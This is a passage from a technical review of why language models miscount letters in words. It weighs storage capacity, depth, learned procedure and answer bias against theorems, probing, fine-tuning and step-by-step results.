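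A random change of the same size would show how much any such disturbance moves the logits. Changing the number of r's while the question asks about e's would test whether the effect is specific to the requested letter. The experiment should include prompts that the model originally answered correctly, because the list-counting edits broke so many of those. It also needs a case in which the edit is known to work. For example, Qwen2.5-3B counts repeated words correctly, so the same kind of edit should change its answers there. If the edit changes those answers but doesn't affect letter-counting answers at any layer, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't use the letter count that the probe finds.

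## Whether the limit is capacity or computation

Editing a decoded count would show whether a model uses it, but not whether a model of the same size could count letters correctly with different weights. Datta and colleagues believe it could. They conclude that the bottleneck is learned computation rather than representational capacity, because even their smallest models encode the count. But having room for a representation is only one kind of capacity. At least four limits could lead to the same wrong answers:

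- Room: the model's vectors and weights are too small to hold the letters of its tokens, or the counts.
- Depth: the model has too few layers to find the letters, select the requested one, add up its occurrences and turn the total into a digit within one run.
- Procedure: the model is large and deep enough, but training has not produced weights that carry out these steps for letters inside a token.
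- Preference: the weights do carry out the steps, but a learned preference for a common answer such as "1" outweighs the result.

Room and depth are capacity limits, while procedure and preference depend on what the model has learned. The table shows what results to expect if each of the four were the only limit. "Spelled-out input" means the prompt contains the letters as separate tokens and the model still answers in one step.

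| Limit | Larger models | Longer words | Spelled-out input | Fine-tuning on letter counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | Better if wider | Worse, as there are more letters to store | Much better, as the prompt supplies the letters | Little gain on new words |
| Depth | Better if deeper | Worse if there are more tokens to combine | Better, as some steps drop out | Little gain in one-step answers |
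| Procedure | Better only if training produces the procedure | Depends on the training | Better if the model can count separate items | Large gain |
| Preference | No gain unless the preference weakens | Worse only because true counts are higher | Better only if the evidence for the count gets stronger | Large gain, for all letters |

Several limits can also apply at once. A poor counting procedure gives weak evidence for the right digit, so even a mild bias toward "1" decides the answer.

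### Theorems about counting tokens

Most theory about counting in transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, concerns counting tokens in a sequence. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) study when transformers can count how often the last token of a sequence occurs in it. For "a a b b a c c d a", the answer is 4. They relate the difficulty of this task to the vector width d, the number of different tokens m and the sequence length n.

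If the embedding dimension d is at least the number of token types m, one layer is enough to count. Each type of token gets its own direction, at right angles to the others, and an attention head combines the vectors into a histogram of the sequence. An MLP block then reads the entry for the requested token. Because attention computes averages, the histogram gives each token's share of the sequence, and the model also needs the sequence length n to turn that share into a count. If m is at least 2d, the directions overlap, and for some inputs the histogram's error grows at least in proportion to √n.

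A second method, CountAttend, works with much narrower vectors. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so with c copies each one receives an attention weight of 1/c. An MLP block then converts 1/c back into c. This gets harder as counts grow because 1/99 and 1/100 are much closer together than 1/2 and 1/3, so the block's width has to grow in proportion to n.

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová's *Counting in Small Transformers* similarly distinguishes inventory-based counting, which relies on a stored list of possible tokens, from relation-based counting, which compares tokens with one another.

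Neither method comes near its limits on a ten-letter word. There are 26 letters, and the vectors have a few thousand dimensions. CountAttend would need an MLP block with a width on the order of ten units, while real models have thousands. Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound for models with any number of layers:

error ≥ N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

The bound applies to some sequence of N + 1 tokens. H is the number of attention heads per layer, L is the number of layers, and R is the maximum length of an embedding. K₁ and K₂ limit how much the attention heads and MLP blocks can magnify a difference between two inputs. With N = 10, m = 26 and d = 4,096, the denominator is about 0.0008, so the bound is above zero only if (H·K₁·K₂)^L · R is below 0.004. In a model with 32 heads, 36 layers and K₁ = K₂ = 1, that quantity is 32³⁶ · R, so the theorem doesn't rule out a perfect count.

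The experiments in the same paper also involve much harder conditions. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers, with vectors of 16 to 64 numbers, to count the tokens in sequences of 50 to 200. As the number of different tokens grew, the error relative to the average count rose until the models did no better than guessing that average. Wider vectors, more layers and more heads delayed this but did not prevent it.

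In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) identify a different problem, representational collapse. They compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. If the model's information about position fades with distance, the final vectors for the two sequences become more similar as the sequences get longer, until they are indistinguishable at the computer's limited numerical precision.

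A simple average illustrates this. If a single 0 appears among ones, its share is 1/10 in a sequence of ten tokens and 1/11 in a sequence of eleven. Those values are easy to tell apart, but 1/300 and 1/301 round to the same number in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. In one test, Barbero and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 to copy the last element of a sequence of ones ending in a 0, and it began to answer "one" at about 300 elements.

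They also describe over-squashing, in which information from many positions has to reach the single final vector, and the model loses sensitivity to individual tokens. This too is a problem with long inputs, but a letter-counting question has perhaps a dozen tokens.

So none of these bounds explains a wrong count for a ten-letter word. They also leave out how the model gets the letters. The letters of "strawberry" are not tokens in the sequence, so to count them in one step, the model must first get them from the word's token or tokens, which requires storing spellings in its weights. A rough calculation suggests the weights have enough room. Identifying one of 26 letters takes about 4.7 bits, so the spellings of 150,000 tokens with six letters each take about 4.2 million bits. In a model with 3 billion weights, that is one bit for every 700 weights or so.

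### How many layers a letter count needs

A single MLP block could select the requested letter and count it, provided the earlier layers deliver the right inputs. Suppose the vector at some position holds n(x), the number of times each letter x occurs in the word, and q(x), which is 1 for the requested letter and 0 for all others. The block needs one unit per letter:

u(x) = max(0, n(x) + 10·q(x) − 10)

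When the question asks for the r's in "strawberry", u(r) is max(0, 3 + 10 − 10), or 3. For y, which the question doesn't ask about, u(y) is max(0, 1 − 10), or 0. As long as no letter occurs more than ten times, the sum of the 26 units is the requested count, c. The output layer can then convert c into a digit using rows like those described earlier, which give digit k a logit of kc − k²/2.

A model would need a few more layers to combine a word's tokens and to move information between positions. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so a model need not run out of them, but a trained model may still finish the early steps too late to leave enough layers for the last ones. Hiraoka and Inui found that when LLaMA3-8B spells a word, the next letter becomes easy to decode only about 45% of the way through the model. If letters become usable equally late in a counting question, the model has to select the matching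 letters, add them up and output the count in roughly the last 17 of its 32 layers.

The best evidence for a depth limit comes from lists. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that lower layers encode small counts and higher layers encode larger ones, so a model could run out of layers on a long list. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, attribute models' failures on long lists to this limit. They gave models lists that repeat one word, such as "apple, apple, apple", and found that Qwen2.5-7B became less confident beyond about ten items.

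Their own results suggest that training matters more than depth on lists of moderate length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B belongs to the same family and size class as Qwen2.5-7B but specialises in mathematics. When both had to give only the final number, their accuracy was as follows:

| Items in the list | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 38% | 95% |
| 21–30 | 13% | 54% |
| 31–40 | 6% | 4% |
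| 41–50 | 0% | 4% |

Training makes a large difference for up to 30 items. Beyond that, both models fail, which fits a depth limit better than a training effect. A letter seldom appears more than three or four times in a word, far below the lengths at which either model fails.

### Larger models and instruction tuning

Datta and colleagues compared models of 2 to 3 billion parameters with models of 7 to 9 billion and found near-random accuracy and similar late-layer profiles in both groups. They infer that scale does not help. In their abstract, they also suggest that such errors can get worse with scale and instruction tuning, but the reported accuracies don't show this.

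A larger model could represent the count better without becoming more accurate, because any model that always answers "1" scores 33% on their balanced test. Datta and colleagues expect larger models to encode letters more strongly, but Acharya and colleagues found no reliable growth with model size in the spelling stored with a word. They did find that the late signal that appears when a prompt asks about the word grew with size, up to 14 billion parameters.

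Datta and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 struggles with letter counts unless it can reason in steps or use tools. Scale had not removed the problem, then, but it may have reduced it. GPT-4o made far fewer errors than the small models, though on different tests, and it differs from them in training as well as size. Larni and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3.5 models were better at the related task of counting all the characters in a string.

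Models of similar size can also differ greatly in how well they count. Yehudai and colleagues tested one model of 2 to 4 billion parameters from each of the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. They asked how often a token occurred in a sequence and required an immediate answer. The errors of Llama and Gemma grew steeply with sequence length. Qwen and Phi did much better, which the researchers attribute to training on code, mathematics and synthetic logic problems. Yet when Datta and colleagues ask the same Qwen model, Qwen2.5-3B, for a letter count, it nearly always answers "1". It appears to have learned a procedure for counting separate tokens but does not apply it to the letters inside them.

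Datta and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed which answers most of the models they tested favoured, but accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that further training can easily shift a model's preference without improving its count. The result doesn't show whether a model can learn to count letters, because general instruction tuning may include little practice at it. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try fine-tuning on the task.

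Practice on one famous example may not generalise either. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* includes screenshots from November 2025 of ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 making mistakes on slight variants of the strawberry question, and suggests that developers had trained recent models on the original. In another example, Gemini miscounts when "strawberry" has an extra r and the prompt adds a distracting parenthesis. Memorisation could explain this error, but so could the way models process typos. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, Llama2-7B often matched a misspelled word to the correct one, and a model that does this would tend to count the letters of the usual spelling.

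### Fine-tuning on letter counts

Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 7,790 English words paired with the number of r's in each, then tested it on another 7,790 words. They repeated the training for the letters a and m and tested every version on all three letters. The table gives the error rates.

| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
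| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Each fine-tuned version of GPT-4o is nearly perfect on the letter it was trained to count. The training examples contained only words and numbers, so the model presumably learned to answer without spelling out the word first. Fine-tuning changed the model's weights but not its architecture, so insufficient capacity or depth cannot explain most of GPT-4o's original errors.

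What the model learned is less clear. Conde and colleagues suggest that it learned how many r's each token contains. That could explain the result for r, since the test words share many tokens with the training words. It doesn't explain why training on r also cut the errors on m from 11.77% to 1.60%. The model must also have learned something that applies to other letters, such as a better procedure or a weaker bias toward certain answers.

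The results for the letter a complicate both explanations. Fine-tuning on r or m left the error rate for a at about 13%, although the model could learn to count a's when trained on them. If fine-tuning only removed a general preference, it should have helped with all three letters. The true counts may partly explain the difference, because many English words contain no m. If fine-tuning mainly taught GPT-4o to recognise when a letter is absent, it would help more with m than with a more common letter. Error rates broken down by true count would test this, but Conde and colleagues report only totals.

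Fine-tuning worked very well on the letter used in training, at least for GPT-4o. This conflicts with a common view that explicit reasoning reliably fixes letter counting, while scale and fine-tuning do not. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which uses letter counting to check whether a model's reasoning setting produces careful work, cites earlier studies for that view. One of them, *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), tested models on 500 words.

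It may not work as well in small models. The closest evidence is from Qwen3-8B, where Garcia's LoRA repair got only about half of the letter counts right, although retraining the digit rows did much better.

### How spelling skills appear in training

Size can affect how quickly a model learns a skill even when a small model has the capacity to learn it. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 19 text-editing tasks. Twelve, such as removing every r from a sentence or reversing its letters, require knowledge of characters. None involves counting. In the main experiments the tokens were random strings of equal length, so a model could not use meaning or grammar to infer their letters.

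Accuracy on the character tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. Cosma and colleagues compared ordinary models with models that had an extra module of about 1 million parameters, which lets each token attend to its own characters. The table shows when character skills emerged, meaning the training step at which accuracy first exceeded 0.5%. All the models used four-character tokens.

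| Tokens in the vocabulary | Vector width | Parameters | Ordinary model | With character module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 512 | 10 million | Not within 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 1,024 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 2,048 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 512 | 10 million | Not within 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 1,024 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 2,048 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

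Wider models learned the skills much sooner. With 8,192 tokens, an ordinary model needed 150 million parameters to learn about as fast as an 11-million-parameter model with direct access to characters. Either limited size or missing spelling information can therefore keep a skill from appearing within a given amount of training, so the two can be hard to tell apart.

Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise with percolation theory, which describes how a network becomes connected as links accumulate. In their account, the model gradually learns links between tokens and characters, and it generalises once enough of them are in place. For a vocabulary of V tokens with K characters each, the time to emergence should be proportional to √(V·K). Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay emergence by a factor of √2, or 1.41. In the table, the factor is 1.44 for a width of 1,024 and 1.36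 for 2,048.

When trained on real Wikipedia sentences with the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 tokenizers, the ordinary model did not learn the character tasks, while the model with the character module improved a lot. These models were tiny, and the 0.5% threshold marks when a skill begins to appear, not when it is mastered. Large models evidently learn to spell, since LLaMA3-8B spells most of its tokens correctly.

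Other researchers try to supply the missing links through the training text. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *StochasTok*, regard tokenization as a key cause of letter-counting errors. Their method runs after the ordinary tokenizer and randomly splits some tokens into smaller ones, so a model might see "example" as one token in one place and as "exam" and "ple" in another. Kaushal and Mahowald had earlier tried a similar idea on simple word embeddings and found modest gains. *StochasTok* applies it to language models, either throughout the main training or afterwards, to improve an existing model's knowledge of the parts of its tokens.

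The retrofit doesn't change the model's size, so it suggests a gap in training more than a lack of capacity. But knowing the parts of a token better doesn't necessarily give the model a better procedure for counting them. Uzan and Pinter found that the way a tokenizer splits a word is only weakly related to whether models count its letters correctly, so easier access to spelling may remove only part of the error.

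### Why writing the letters out helps

When a model writes "s t r a w b e r r y" before it answers, three things change:

- The letters now occupy separate positions, so attention heads can compare each one with the requested letter, as in CountAttend.
- Every r enters the next run as the same token with the same embedding, instead of as part of a vector that mixes it with other letters.
- The model gets more runs through its layers. If a 36-layer model writes ten letters and then a number, its layers run eleven times, so information can pass through up to 396 layers on the way to the answer.

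A running tally simplifies the task further. If the model writes "r 1" at the first r, "r 2" at the second and "r 3" at the third, each step only requires determining whether to add one, and the last step only requires copying a number already in the text. This could also overcome a bias toward "1", because a "3" written right before the answer is much stronger evidence than a weak signal in a vector.

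*Counting on Thinking* (2026) studies a task in which letters arrive one at a time, and hypothesizes that thinking builds a count that is missing when the model answers directly. It also proposes a way to test whether a model follows the counting rule. In a correct count, every occurrence adds exactly one, whether it comes early or late, so a model is not simply counting if some positions affect its answer more than others.

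Hasani and colleagues tested how intermediate steps affect counting, using lists instead of letters. They divided each list into groups with vertical bars, such as "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple", and asked the model to write the count for each group before giving the total. They compared this with three simpler conditions. The table shows accuracy for the shortest and longest lists in the test of open-weight models.

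| Input and answer | Qwen2.5-7B, 11–20 items | Qwen2.5-7B, 41–50 | Llama 3 8B, 11–20 | Llama 3 8B, 41–50 | Gemma 3 27B, 11–20 | Gemma 3 27B, 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list, total only | 38% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One list, "step by step" | 45% | 0% | 29% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Groups, total only | 20% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 30% | 17% |
| Groups, each count written first | 95% | 24% | 84% | 26% | 100% | 50% |

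Only combining groups with written counts helped consistently. On lists of 91 to 100 items, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 24% to 86%. A general request to count step by step did little for most models and made Llama 3 8B worse, so extra text is not enough unless it divides the task into parts the model can handle.

Hasani and colleagues traced how this works in Qwen2.5-7B. The model's internal count restarts at each bar, and the last item and comma of a group hold that group's count. Zeroing those tokens' activations sharply lowered the probability that the model would write the group's correct count. Attention heads, mainly in layer 22, carry the count to the place where the model writes it. When it writes the total, the model attends to the written counts and hardly at all to the original list.

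They confirmed the last step by swapping activations between two answers. In one answer the model had written group counts of 7, 4 and 8, which add up to 19, and in the other 5, 6 and 3, which add up to 14. They swapped the second group's activations at the colon, the space and the group's number in layers 18 to 24, so the expected totals became 21 and 12. Across many such pairs, the models' answers shifted towards the new totals.

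When the models had to give only the total, they often failed to add up the groups. For lists of 11 to 30 items, the answer was exactly the size of the largest group in 43.6% of Llama 3 8B's errors and 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's. But this is not a fixed limit for models of this size, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when asked for only the total of grouped lists, was right 97% of the time on the shortest lists and 75% on the longest. If it gave only the total, as instructed, it had learned to add the groups within one run.

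Models also make mistakes when they write out the steps. In an example from *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), a model writes "S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y", then reports one r, and finally answers "2". Yehudai and colleagues found that Gemma 2 still failed on longer sequences when it reasoned step by step. It lost its place, inserted tokens that were not in the original and sometimes wrote as if it had run code. Most of the errors that Hasani and colleagues analysed were in the group counts rather than the final sum.

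Writing the letters out eases all four limits, so the improvement doesn't show which one caused the one-step error. A more informative test would give the model a word already spelled out and still require an immediate answer. This supplies the letters in separate positions but allows no extra runs. If the model then answers correctly, it has enough depth to count separated letters, and clear evidence can overcome its preference for "1". Qwen2.5-3B might do well on this test, since its errors were comparatively small when Yehudai and colleagues asked it to count separate tokens.

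### From "decodable" to "not a capacity problem"

The inference by Datta and colleagues holds if capacity means room to store spelling. If a probe can recover letter counts from a word's last token with over 80% accuracy, the model can't be missing most of the relevant spelling information. Shortcuts such as word length may inflate that accuracy, but other evidence also suggests that models store a good deal of spelling. A lack of room for letters therefore probably doesn't explain the near-random answers.

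The same result provides little evidence about depth or about the step that selects the requested letter. Each probe covers a single letter, so its success doesn't test whether the model can select the right one. The probe also uses activations at the word's position, before the model has moved any information to the answer position. A model that stored every spelling perfectly but had no layers left for selecting and adding would give the same probe results and the same wrong answers.

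In the final counting task of Acharya and colleagues, a single probe for all letters, applied at the answer position, beat the nuisance floor in most of the models. Part of the requested count therefore seems to be available there. In those cases, the model is less likely to have had too few layers before that point. But even the best probe was wrong on about a third of the words, which is also compatible with a selection step that works poorly.

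Those who suspect a capacity limit can argue that constructions such as the 26-unit block leave out competition within the model. The same weights and layers are also used for every other task, and letter counts contribute almost nothing to predicting ordinary text. Training may therefore never give letter counts enough of a small model's capacity, even though the model would have room if it did nothing else. Cosma and colleagues found that wider models learned character skills several times faster, and the late signal grows with model size. Both results support this argument. On this view, "capacity" means what a model of a given size can learn in ordinary training, and larger models have more of it.

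The opposing argument is that size cannot be the limit if training on a few thousand examples removes it. After such training, GPT-4o's error rate on r fell from 15.25% to 0.74% without a larger model or, presumably, any intermediate steps. Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematical counterpart are similar in size but differ by 57 points on lists of 11 to 20 items. Such differences are hard to explain unless training often leaves capacity unused.

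The second argument is stronger for GPT-4o than for the models in which researchers have measured the representation-output gap. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but the model probably has far more than 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on one-step letter counts would provide the missing evidence. The training and test sets should balance the true counts and share no tokens, and some letters should appear only in the test set.

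If a few dozen training examples brought accuracy on all letters close to the best probe's, a preference for "1" would most likely have caused the original errors. If the model needed thousands of examples but could then also count letters it had not been trained on, it probably lacked a procedure but could learn one. Success only on the trained letters would suggest that it had memorised counts for each token or learned a separate rule for each letter. If it kept failing on new words while larger models succeeded after the same training, limited capacity would again be a serious explanation. Spelled-out input could then help show whether the model lacked the capacity to store the letters or to carry out the steps that follow.
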